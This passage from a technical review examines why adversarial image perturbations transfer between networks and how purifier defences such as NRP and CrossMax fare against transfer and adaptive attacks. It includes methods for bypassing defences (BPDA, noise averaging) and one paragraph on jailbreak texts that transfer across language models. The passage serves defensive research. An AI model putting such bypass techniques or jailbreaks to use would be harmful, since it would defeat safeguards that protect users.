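where s is the same for all networks and r_k is specific to one. Suppose also that the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to s and to each other. Averaging over K surrogates leaves s unchanged and shrinks the specific part by a factor of √K. If all gradients have length one and any two have a cosine of c, the cosine between the averaged gradient and the gradient of an unseen network is

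$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c+(1-c)/K}} .$$

With c = 0.05, this gives 0.05 for one surrogate, 0.09 for four and 0.20 for 64, and it cannot exceed 0.22. The ensemble therefore favors directions that the networks share, and the attacker does not need to know what those directions are. This calculation leaves out the sign function and assumes that the victim shares as much with the surrogates as they share with each other, which is doubtful for a defended victim.

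Smoothing could have a similar effect. If the part of the gradient that models share is mostly low-frequency and the parts specific to each model are mostly high-frequency, blurring weakens the specific parts more. Ordinary networks probably share some high-frequency components as well, since Sharma and colleagues found no benefit from removing high frequencies when both the surrogates and the victim were ordinary. A defended network and an ordinary one seem to share mainly low-frequency components.

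### Vulnerability monoculture

If shared features cause transfer, models with more in common should be easier to fool with the same perturbation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, test this by asking how many different attacks it takes to fool most of a pool of models. Given M models and an input x, their measure is

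$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac1M\min\Big\{|V| : \text{the inputs in } V \text{ together fool at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\Big\}.$$

Every input in the set V is an altered version of x within the budget, and a model counts as fooled if any of them fools it. If the aim is to fool all of ten models, the value is 0.1 when one altered image is enough and 1 when each model needs its own. A low value indicates what Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a vulnerability monoculture.

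Finding the smallest set is impractical for large pools, so a greedy search approximates it. The search attacks all the models together, removes those that the attack fools, and repeats on the rest. The result is an upper limit on the true minimum, and a better attack might find a smaller set.

They first compared three pools of networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the middle pool also differed in training details, and those in the most diverse pool differed in architecture too. The most diverse pool needed the most attacks, especially at a small budget. It also included convolutional networks that the least diverse pool lacked, so some of its advantage may come from individual models being harder to fool.

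In a second experiment that deals with that problem better, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues further trained 20 networks from the diverse pool on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single "teacher" network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while each network remained about as hard to fool individually. This fits the shared-feature explanation well. But the networks also shared their new training images, so the teacher may not explain all of the change.

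They found the same tendency in language models, where the attacks were short texts that make a model comply with a harmful request. Fooling every model in a pool of eight took 5.4 attacks on average at first, 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a pool of six, the averages were 3.3, 3.1 and 1.7.

For image classifiers, the evidence comes only from MNIST, whose small images differ greatly from ImageNet photographs. The attacker also had full access to every model in the pool, so the experiments show how much the weaknesses of known models overlap. They don't test how well an attack on some of those models would transfer to a model outside the pool. If the overlap causes transfer, defenders might reduce transfer by training models to differ from one another.

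### Flat regions of the loss

An attacker can also improve transfer by looking for an image whose neighbours have a high loss too. The victim's loss will not have exactly the same shape as the surrogate's, so if the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak at the finished image, the victim's peak may lie slightly to one side and the attack may miss it. A broad plateau makes such a miss less likely. If this explanation is right, then of two images with the same loss on the surrogate, the one in the flatter region will transfer better.

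Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to measure flatness. Let J_S be the surrogate's loss and B the set of images within a distance ξ of the adversarial image x. In terms of the loss that the attacker wants to raise, their measures are

$$\Psi_0(x)=\max_{x'\in B}\big[J_S(x)-J_S(x')\big],\qquad \Psi_1(x)=\xi\max_{x'\in B}\big\|\nabla J_S(x')\big\|_2 .$$

Ψ₀ is the largest fall in the loss nearby, and Ψ₁ is the steepest slope nearby multiplied by the distance. The researchers combine them as Ψ = βΨ₀ + (1 − β)Ψ₁, where β lies between 0 and 1, because they think an attack that uses only one can settle in a deceptively flat region.

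This gives a bound on how well the attack transfers. If J_V is the victim's loss and D is the largest discrepancy between the two models' losses in the neighbourhood, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\in B}\big[J_V(x')\big]\ \ge\ J_S(x)-\Psi(x)-D .$$

By definition, the surrogate's loss can fall by at most Ψ₀ anywhere in the neighbourhood. It also can't fall by more than Ψ₁, because a path of length ξ cannot descend further than ξ times the steepest slope. The fall is therefore at most a weighted average of Ψ₀ and Ψ₁, and the victim's loss differs from the surrogate's by at most D.

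The bound assumes a smooth loss, and its slope term requires distance to be Euclidean. Zhang and colleagues built their attack on this bound, but the attack samples each pixel value independently within 48 of its current value, which can move an image much further than a Euclidean distance of 48. The bound also applies to the victim's average loss over the neighbourhood, so it guarantees nothing about the single image that the attacker submits.

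The bound is informative only if D is small. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 8 and Ψ is 1. If D is 3, the victim's average loss is at least 4, which is high. If D is 9, the lower limit is −2, which is useless because cross-entropy is never negative. The attacker can reduce Ψ by finding a flatter region but cannot reduce D without choosing better surrogates, so flatness helps only when the models are already similar.

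Zhang and colleagues compared their attack, AFA, with RAP and PGN, using Inception-v3 as the only surrogate. RAP searches for small changes in the loss, and PGN searches for small gradients. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 80.6 | 8.3 | 23.7 |
| PGN | 90.5 | 46.2 | 50.7 |
| AFA | 95.2 | 50.9 | 56.7 |

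AFA's lead is weaker evidence for the combined flatness measure than it appears. At each sampled point, the attack computes a gradient g₀ and three more gradients at nearby points, then combines them as

$$g_0+g_1+g_2+g_3+\lambda\big[\beta(g_1-g_0)+(1-\beta)(g_3-g_2)\big].$$

The bracketed part is what remains of the flatness measure after approximation. With the reported settings, β is 0.5 and λ is about 0.003, so the bracket changes the weight of each gradient by less than 0.2%. The attack is therefore almost exactly a plain sum of gradients from nearby images. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack did much worse when they kept the bracket but left out the extra g₁, g₂ and g₃.

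The results still fit a simpler version of the flatness explanation, since adding up gradients from nearby images raises the loss across the whole neighbourhood. They give little evidence on whether deceptive flatness is a common problem or whether the combined measure solves it. AFA also needs 800 gradients per image (ten steps, 20 samples per step and four gradients per sample), while the ordinary momentum attack needs ten.

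Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around a few adversarial images along two random directions, and it was flattest around AFA's images. But in a space with so many dimensions, two random directions are unlikely to include the ones in which the surrogate and the victim differ most.

### Shifting or smoothing?

The explanations based on shared features, low frequencies and flatness can all be true at once. Networks may share features because they learn from similar data, and the features that defended networks share with ordinary ones may be mostly low-frequency. An attack that searches for flat regions of the loss may be less likely to exploit a feature specific to the surrogate. Maximizing the translation-invariant objective favors a limited kind of flatness, because the loss must be high on average across shifted copies of the image.

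Regions and frequency compete more directly, as explanations of why the kernel works. To separate them, an experimenter could run four attacks on the same surrogates, with the same budget and number of steps, and test them on the same defended models:

| Gradient used at each step | All frequencies | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| From the unshifted image | Ordinary attack | Smoothing without shifts |
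| Averaged over shifted copies, each moved back into place | Shifts without added smoothing | Shifts and smoothing |

The shifted attacks would need gradients from a random sample of shifts, because the kernel shortcut replaces shifting with smoothing.

If averaging over shifted copies helps because it makes the perturbation depend less on the surrogate's regions, it should improve transfer even when both attacks are limited to low frequencies. If frequency matters instead, the two low-frequency attacks should transfer about equally well. Averaging might still help in the first column, but only to the extent that it makes the perturbation smoother, which the experimenter could check by measuring the perturbation's frequencies.

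Sharma and colleagues ran both attacks in the top row and found that low frequencies gave a large gain against defended models. Frequency is therefore the better-supported explanation for now, but without results from the bottom row, it is unclear whether shifting adds anything of its own.

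## Why are they used to test defences that claim robustness to unseen attacks?

The success of translation-invariant ensemble attacks in 2019 gave researchers a ready-made test for new defences. Many defences learn from adversarial examples made with one or two attacks, and their designers claim that they also resist other attacks. Checking that claim requires a strong attack that differs from the ones used in training.

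The translation-invariant ensemble attack is useful for this partly because it needs no gradient through the defence. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values before classifying an image. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the whole system doesn't show an attacker how to change the image, and the defence looks robust even if many images within the budget would fool it. A transfer attack avoids this problem, so a defence that resists direct attacks but fails on transferred images is probably masking its gradients. The smoothing kernel also makes the test especially hard for filters and denoisers, which may leave smooth perturbations largely intact, as HGD probably did.

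The test is also easy to repeat. The images don't depend on the victim, so a researcher can make 1,000 of them once and give the same files to any number of defences. Any difference in success rate then comes from the defences. Adaptive attacks don't allow this comparison because the attacker has to redesign them for each defence, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacker did it badly.

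### The Neural Representation Purifier

The best-known defence tested this way is the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), from Naseer, Khan and colleagues' *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They wanted a purifier that could protect any vision system without retraining, so they looked for perturbations that disturb what many networks have in common, rather than training it on attacks against a particular classifier.

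They call their training attack the self-supervised perturbation (SSP). It uses a VGG-16 network that someone has already trained on ImageNet, and reads off the values in one of its middle layers, known as features. If F(x) stands for the features of image x, the attack looks for the image x′ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \Delta(x,x')=d\big(F(x),F(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon ,$$

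where d is the mean absolute difference. The steps are the same as in I-FGSM, with this distance in place of the classifier's loss. The attack starts by adding random noise, because the distance is zero at the original image and its gradient gives no useful direction there. The attack needs no label, since the clean image itself serves as the reference. This is what "self-supervised" means here.

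The idea came from observing that I-FGSM's images transfer less well as the number of steps grows. Naseer and colleagues found that the change in features also shrinks, whereas with momentum both the change and the success rate hold steady. They conclude that distorting features directly improves transfer. This correlation is weak evidence for that, but SSP does work well as an attack. Computed on VGG-16, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 from 100% to 14.1%, while DIM reduced it to 21.5%. Against the adversarially trained version of that network, DIM did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 53.7%, compared with 58.0% for SSP. SSP ran for up to 100 steps and DIM for ten, so the comparison somewhat favours SSP.

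### Training the purifier

The training involves three networks. The purifier P is trained to recover the clean image from a perturbed one. The VGG network, which stays fixed, supplies the features. The critic C learns to tell purified images from clean ones. The purifier and critic improve together, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), except that the purifier restores existing images instead of generating new ones.

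The purifier minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L=\lambda\,\Delta\big(x,P(x')\big)+\gamma\,\big\|P(x')-x\big\|_2-\alpha\log\sigma\big(C(P(x'))-C(x)\big).$$

The first part is the feature loss, which measures how far the purified image's VGG features are from those of the clean image. The second compares the pixels directly and encourages smoothness. The third depends on the critic's scores, which are higher for images that look more like clean ones. The function σ turns the difference between the two images' scores into a number between 0 and 1. Before the weight α is applied, the penalty is 0.69 if the critic scores both images equally and 3.05 if it scores the purified image three points lower. This third part pushes the purifier to restore texture that the pixel loss alone would blur. The weights are λ = 1, γ = 0.01 and α = 0.005.

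Restoration networks often have a direct connection from input to output, so that they only need to learn the correction. Naseer and colleagues left out this connection because it could carry the perturbation through to the output. They trained the purifier without labels, using 128 by 128 pixel crops from 25,000 randomly chosen photographs in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

They describe the method as adversarial training in the input space, because the attack maximises a feature distance that the purifier then minimises. This description is loose, because in their algorithm the attack computes the features of x′ directly, without passing x′ through the purifier. The VGG network never changes either, so the attack does not adapt as the purifier improves, unlike in ordinary adversarial training. NRP therefore never trains on images designed to survive purification.

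### From 82.6% to 31.9%

According to the abstract, NRP reduces the success rate of the translation-invariant ensemble attack to 31.9%, from 82.6% for the previous state of the art. The 82.6% is for HGD, and the 31.9% is for NRP placed in front of the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 from Tramèr and colleagues. The attack is TI-DIM on the same four surrogates that Dong and colleagues (2019) used, with a budget of 16.

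The body of the paper gives the starting point as 79.8%, the figure for total variation minimisation (TVM). The lowest earlier figure in the results is 74.5%, for APE-GAN, another purifier trained with a GAN. Compared with APE-GAN, the reduction is 43 points, not 51.

HGD is also hard to compare with NRP because it combines four classifiers, while NRP protects a single one. The figures for the five earlier defences match those from 2019, so they probably describe the original systems. Comparing the same classifier with and without NRP shows its effect more clearly. The table shows success rates in percent for attacks on all four surrogates. The first row comes from Dong and colleagues (2019). "Super-resolution" is a defence that enlarges the image and fills in detail.

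| In front of the classifier | MI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 45.9 | 78.0 |
| Super-resolution | 65.2 | 79.3 | 84.9 |
| APE-GAN | 44.6 | 59.6 | 74.5 |
| NRP | 10.1 | 11.4 | 31.9 |

NRP reduced the success rate by 46 points, a large effect. The table's caption indicates that the rows for APE-GAN and super-resolution describe the same classifier. If so, APE-GAN barely helped against TI-DIM and made the other two attacks more successful, and super-resolution made all three more successful.

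Some of the remaining 31.9% are images that the protected classifier gets wrong even without an attack. On unaltered test images, the classifier was right 97.8% of the time alone and 95.6% with NRP, so these errors account for at most about four points. FGSM's success rate against NRP was only 3.1% to 3.7%, which is oddly lower than the 4.4% error on clean images. The difference is about ten images out of 1,000, but it would make sense if NRP handles perturbed images slightly better than clean ones, since all its training inputs were perturbed.

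Adding the smoothing kernel to DIM raised the success rate against NRP from 11.4% to 31.9%. This gain of about 20 points is as large as the kernel's average gain against the eight earlier defences. Using several surrogates also helped, since TI-DIM with a single surrogate succeeded on only 11.0% to 20.8% of images. If Naseer and colleagues had tested NRP only with DIM, they would have measured a success rate just over a third as high as with the translation-invariant version, and overestimated NRP's robustness.

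### What the other experiments add

The cross-domain attack (CDA), which several of the same researchers had developed, uses a trained network to generate perturbations. At a budget of 16, CDA trained on ImageNet reduced the accuracy of the unprotected Inception-ResNet-v2 to 30.9%. With NRP, accuracy was 96.0%, no lower than on clean images. CDA and TI-DIM are almost equally strong against the unprotected classifier, fooling it on 69% and 78% of images, and NRP was trained on neither. Yet NRP still failed on nearly a third of TI-DIM's images, so a defence's success against one unseen attack does not reliably predict its success against another.

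Naseer and colleagues also put NRP in front of Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. The CDA attack had reduced the network's detection score from 59.9 to 8.1, and NRP brought it back to 50.3. NRP also lowered the score on clean images, from 59.9 to 54.4. The purifier needed no further training for detection, which supports their claim that it works across tasks.

They then changed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. Without the feature loss, the purifier did not learn anything useful. Leaving out the pixel loss made it slightly worse, and so did replacing the critic's loss with the one from an ordinary GAN. The same purifier trained on Gaussian noise did badly against translation-invariant attacks, and one trained on FGSM images did somewhat better but still worse than NRP.

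The choice of training perturbations therefore matters a lot. But it is unclear whether NRP does better because of self-supervision, since FGSM and random noise are both weak attacks. A purifier trained on images from DIM or the momentum method would have been a more informative comparison. If it had done as well as NRP, the benefit would come from training on strong perturbations rather than from avoiding labels.

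In one experiment, Naseer and colleagues gave the attacker some knowledge of the defence. They trained two purifiers with different architectures using NRP's data and training method, put each one in front of a 152-layer ResNet, and ran TI-DIM on the combination. To get past the purifier, they used BPDA, which passes the image through the purifier but leaves the purifier out when computing the gradient. The images made with the two purifiers fooled the NRP-protected Inception-ResNet-v2 16.1% and 18.8% of the time.

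They compare these rates with the 47.7% that TI-DIM achieved on the same classifier without NRP. A more useful baseline is an attacker who knows nothing about NRP and runs ordinary TI-DIM on the same ResNet, which fooled the protected classifier on 17.8% of images. Knowing the training method therefore barely helped the attacker. That could mean that NRP is hard to exploit or that this was a poor way to use the knowledge. Later evaluations of NRP have given the attacker more access.

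### A different ranking of defences

The choice of test attack can change which defence looks best. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, trained a denoiser called CAFD in much the same way as NRP, but used features from closer to the classifier's decision. For each channel k of a network's last convolutional layer, they multiplied the features f^k by w^k, the weight the network gives that channel for its predicted label. The training attack changed these weighted features as much as possible, without using the true label, and the denoiser learned to restore them.

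They tested CAFD in front of a VGG-19 classifier on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. The table shows error rates in percent. PGD is an iterative attack like I-FGSM that usually starts from a random point within the budget, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks. "Patch training" means adversarial training on images with small adversarial patches.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | TI-DIM |
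|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFD | 7.7 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 58.6 |
| Adversarial training | 7.2 | 31.3 | 32.6 | 40.1 |
| Patch training | 6.4 | 39.0 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| HGD | 10.1 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 90.8 |

On PGD and AutoAttack, CAFD made fewer than half as many errors as adversarial training. On TI-DIM, its error rate was about 18 percentage points higher than adversarial training's and four times its own rate on PGD. Someone who saw only the PGD and AutoAttack results would choose CAFD. CAFD had seen none of the three attacks in training, so the difference can't be due to TI-DIM alone being unseen. CAFD's training attack, like PGD, takes repeated steps without smoothing, which may explain why CAFD makes far fewer errors on PGD than on TI-DIM.

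But this is a looser version of the test than NRP's. Zhou, Gao and colleagues computed the attacks on VGG-19 itself, so the attacker knew the classifier behind the denoiser, and they used no ensemble of surrogates. For the adversarially trained networks, it isn't clear whether they used the original VGG-19 or the retrained one. If they used the retrained one, the test was harder for those defences than for CAFD.

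TI-DIM isn't the strongest attack on every defence. On CIFAR-10, the network with patch training misclassified 28.5% of TI-DIM's images and 47.8% of PGD's. TI-DIM is therefore useful alongside other attacks but cannot replace them.

### What does "unseen" mean?

Researchers call an attack unseen when it uses a new algorithm within the same budget, uses a larger budget, or changes the image in a different way, for instance by bending it. A defence can do well against one kind and badly against another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested all three in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*. They did not use TI-DIM, but their experiments show how much a defence's measured robustness depends on which kind of unseen attack is tested.

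The purifier ARN is designed to discard whatever is specific to an attack. An encoder turns each adversarial image into a set of features, and a second network predicts from these features which attack produced the image. The encoder learns to reduce the accuracy of that prediction to chance. Another term in the loss pushes the features for every attack towards the same bell-shaped distribution, so that features from an unseen attack are more likely to resemble those from training. A decoder then rebuilds the clean image.

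The table shows error rates in percent on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both purifiers were trained on targeted and untargeted PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.3, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | What is new | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.3 | Nothing | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| AutoAttack, budget 0.3 | Algorithm | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| PGD, budget 0.4 | Budget | 75.8 | 15.3 |
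| Spatial transform attack | Moves pixels slightly | 21.3 | 9.1 |
| Wasserstein attack | Moves brightness between pixels | 50.4 | 25.8 |

If "unseen" only meant a new algorithm, HGD and ARN would look equally good, and almost perfect. But raising the budget by a third, with an algorithm HGD was trained on, increased HGD's error from 2% to 76%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues themselves note that perturbations from AutoAttack look much like those from PGD. A new algorithm may therefore produce almost the same images as an old one, and so hardly test generalisation.

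Training a defence on an additional kind of attack can also reduce its error on attacks left out of training. Training ARN on both PGD and the spatial transform attack reduced its error on the Wasserstein attack from 25.8% to 16.3%, although the Wasserstein attack was still not used in training. Its error on untargeted PGD rose from 1.9% to 3.7%.

A change of norm, the way a perturbation's size is measured, is harder to categorise. In *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, Blau, Ganz and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.5. Its accuracy was 69.2% against that attack and 36.2% when the allowed length doubled. When the limit applied instead to the change in each pixel value, accuracy was 29.0% at 8/255 and 0.9% at 16/255.

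In those last two results, the attacks used a different norm from the one in training, and their perturbations could also be much larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each changes by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the limit in training. At 16/255 it is about seven times the limit. The results therefore don't show whether the network failed because of the new norm, the larger perturbations, or both.

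The test with the translation-invariant ensemble attack mostly covers the first meaning. NRP did not train on TI-DIM, but TI-DIM limits the change to each pixel value, as NRP's training attack does. It is a harder test than AutoAttack was for HGD on MNIST because its smooth perturbations look different from fine noise. The test doesn't show what happens at a budget of 32, or when an attacker bends or recolours the image.

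The designers of NRP also knew about TI-DIM, so the attack was unseen only by the network. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, define an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer". TI-DIM had been public for about a year when Naseer and colleagues presented NRP, and they compared alternative designs by their accuracy against translation-invariant attacks. TI-DIM may have influenced the design even if none of its images were in the training data. This problem grows as more researchers use the same attack, because they are likely to publish the designs that do well against it.

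### A benchmark for different kinds of change

The current version of that paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, describes a benchmark for the third meaning. ImageNet-UA tests classifiers against attacks that have no direct limit on how far a pixel value can move. Each attack is a function A that turns an image x and some adjustable settings δ into a new image A(x, δ). In the snow attack, for instance, δ controls the brightness of individual snowflakes. The attacker searches for the settings that fool the classifier, subject to a limit on δ:

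$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon}=\big\{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

This set contains every image the attack may produce from x. Kaufmann and colleagues built 19 such attacks, 18 of them new, and chose eight for the main score. Besides snow, these include overlaying wood grain, warping the image, making it blocky and shifting its colours in horizontal bars. The score, called UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight:

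$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f),$$

where f is the classifier and ε_A the chosen strength of attack A. Designers may not train on any of the eight, but they may use the other eleven to tune a defence.

The benchmark is also a white-box test, meaning the attacker has full access to the classifier. It requires defences to allow gradients, so a defence that depends on masking its gradients doesn't qualify.

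The table shows accuracy in percent. The middle column is for PGD with a limit of 4/255 on each pixel value.

| Classifier | PGD, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, per-value limit | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, Euclidean limit | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base, adversarial training, per-value limit | 57.1 | 25.8 |

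The large ConvNeXt network had no accuracy left under PGD but did better on UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. ConvNeXt, however, is a much bigger and newer network with more training data. The ResNet rows show that adversarial training helps considerably when the architecture stays the same. But a classifier's accuracy under a limit on pixel changes does not determine its accuracy against other kinds of change.

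Kaufmann and colleagues recommend adversarial training with a Euclidean limit as a stronger baseline than training with a per-value limit. For the two ResNet-50s, that advantage comes entirely from one attack, which perturbs the image in JPEG's compressed form. Against it, the Euclidean version classified 39.7% of images correctly and the per-value version 6.9%. Their average accuracies against the other seven attacks were 10.2% and 10.4%.

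The earlier experiments by Kang and colleagues show that training harder against one kind of change can eventually reduce robustness to others. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with per-value limits from 1 to 32, on the 0 to 255 scale. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy that adversarial training against that attack could achieve. As the training limit rose from 4 to 16, the score against per-value attacks improved from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score against six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

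## Does a defence that passes the test resist a determined attacker?

A low success rate for the translation-invariant ensemble attack means that one attack, computed on particular surrogates, mostly failed. A determined attacker can choose other surrogates, study the defence or try several attacks on each image. What matters then is the defence's robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget:

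$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The minimum is 1 only if no allowed perturbation δ causes an error. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run an attack, which picks one δ for each image, and measure the accuracy that remains. The true robust accuracy may be lower, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, therefore describe the result of a suboptimal attack as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

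TI-DIM fooled the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) on 31.9% of images, so the robust accuracy of NRP and its classifier on that image set is at most 68.1%. The true figure could be as low as zero, since later attacks can lower such a bound but not raise it. If TI-DIM fools a defence 82% of the time, the bound is 18%, which is low enough to refute a claim of strong robustness.

Errors on unaltered pictures complicate the success rate but not robust accuracy. A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so a picture that the classifier already gets wrong counts against its robust accuracy.

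Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy if the evaluator counts an image as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30% of images. The bound is 70% if they succeed on the same images and 40% if they succeed on entirely different ones, but the average success rate is 30% in both cases.

A transfer test can also be weak because many of its images are unperturbed. Croce and colleagues retested SODEF, a defence that adds a layer based on a differential equation to an adversarially trained network. They first ran AutoAttack on the network without that layer and gave the resulting images to SODEF, which classified 60.9% correctly. This was higher than the network's own robust accuracy of 53.9%, but most of the transferred images were clean, because AutoAttack returns the original image when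 it finds no adversarial example or when the network already misclassifies the image. When they used an attack that raised the loss on every image, SODEF's accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below that of the network alone.

### NRP after publication

In the repository that holds NRP's code, Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the weights of both the purifier and the classifier can bypass the defence, and they provide a script for doing so. If P is the purifier and f the classifier, the exact gradient is

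$$\nabla_x J\big(f(P(x)),y\big)=\Big(\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z J\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=P(x)} .$$

The script uses the straight-through version of BPDA, which replaces the first factor with the identity matrix. The approximation is reasonable if a small change to the purifier's input produces nearly the same change in its output.

One suggested remedy is to add random noise to each image before purifying it, though this somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. An attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many draws of noise, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). The noise therefore increases the computation an attack needs, but gives little reason to expect robustness against an attacker with enough computing power.

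NRP remains a common target for new transfer attacks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports a success rate above 86.5% against it, and *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) includes it among five widely used defences. Wang and colleagues also tested it in their February 2026 benchmark. The table compares the momentum method on ResNet-50 alone with the equal-weight ensemble, which also uses momentum. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged where a row covers several models.

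| Victim | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| NRP | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 63.0 |
| Four undefended transformers | 22.8 | 54.4 |
| VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 | 49.6 | 99.8 |

The three networks in the last row are unseen victims in the first column and surrogates in the second.

NRP's 93.8% is far above the 10.1% that Naseer and colleagues measured in 2020 for a momentum attack on four surrogates with the same budget. The surrogates were different, but the classifier behind the purifier probably matters more. The 2020 classifier was adversarially trained and resisted most of that attack's images even without NRP.

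Wang and colleagues' description of the experiment does not name the classifier behind NRP. If it was also one of the four surrogates, the 93.8% overstates how well the attack transfers, because the attacker knew the classifier and lacked only the purifier. Other researchers have used the same classifier both as the surrogate and behind NRP, as in an experiment with Inception-v3 in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023). *NCIS* (2021), which proposes another purifier, calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has the classifier's weights but not the purifier's.

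The results hint at which classifier stood behind NRP. Attack success rates against NRP look more like those against the three convolutional networks in the last row than those against the transformers, which would make sense if one of the three stood behind it. An unseen convolutional network similar to the surrogates could give the same pattern. ResNet-50 is less likely, because the common weakness attack (CWA) fooled it on 87.1% of images without any defence and fooled NRP on 96.0%, so NRP would have had to make ResNet-50 considerably easier to fool. The 58.5% is therefore more likely than the 93.8% to measure transfer to an unseen classifier.

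Robust accuracy behind NRP is at most 6.2% at a budget of 16, whichever classifier Wang and colleagues used and whatever the attacker knew.

### Attacks designed for one defence

To build an adaptive attack, the attacker works out which part of the defence is blocking the attack and finds a way around it. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can use an approximate gradient instead, as BPDA does. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over the randomness. If one component distorts the loss, the attacker can remove that component, attack the rest and then test the resulting images on the complete defence.

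Croce and colleagues did this for nine defences that run an extra optimisation on every test image, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. All nine were less robust than their designers had reported. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of one purifier fell from a reported 69.7% to 33.7%, and that of another from 51.0% to 3.7%. The first purifier still helped a good deal, because the classifier behind it had no robust accuracy of its own. But four of the nine defences made an already robust classifier slightly worse, by 1 to 5.5 points. The defences also made classification 2 to 518 times slower.

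No single attack suited all nine defences. Croce and colleagues transferred images from the underlying classifier to SODEF, used BPDA against several other defences, and attacked one using only the labels it returned. A fixed set of transferred images cannot be adapted to each defence in this way. TI-DIM's images exploit errors that the surrogates share with the victim, and the attack has no step for finding errors that the defence introduces.

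An attacker can find such errors even with a different purifier from the one the defender uses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests a group of purifiers, including diffusion-based ones, in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. Ordinary PGD fooled the protected classifier on 25.7% of images on average. Images optimised through one surrogate purifier transferred to others in the group. Naseer and colleagues had found that training a copy of NRP barely helped an attacker, so whether this approach works probably depends on the purifiers and how the attacker uses the surrogate.

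### A self-ensemble

A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, combines many predictions from one network. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise to each and gives the whole stack to the network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers then each score every label. The scores go through an operation called CrossMax, which has three steps:

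1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each label's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that label.
3. For each label, return the third-highest of the resulting scores.

The defence is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the answer. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) reports that the designers claimed a robust accuracy, without adversarial training, of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. When the designers optimised a blank image towards "cat", the result had cat-like features, which was also encouraging because this often happens with robust networks.

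Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked it on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent. From PGD onwards, each row adds a technique to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
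| + averaging over randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more PGD steps on the full defence | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| + several restarts | 3.5 | 0.3 |

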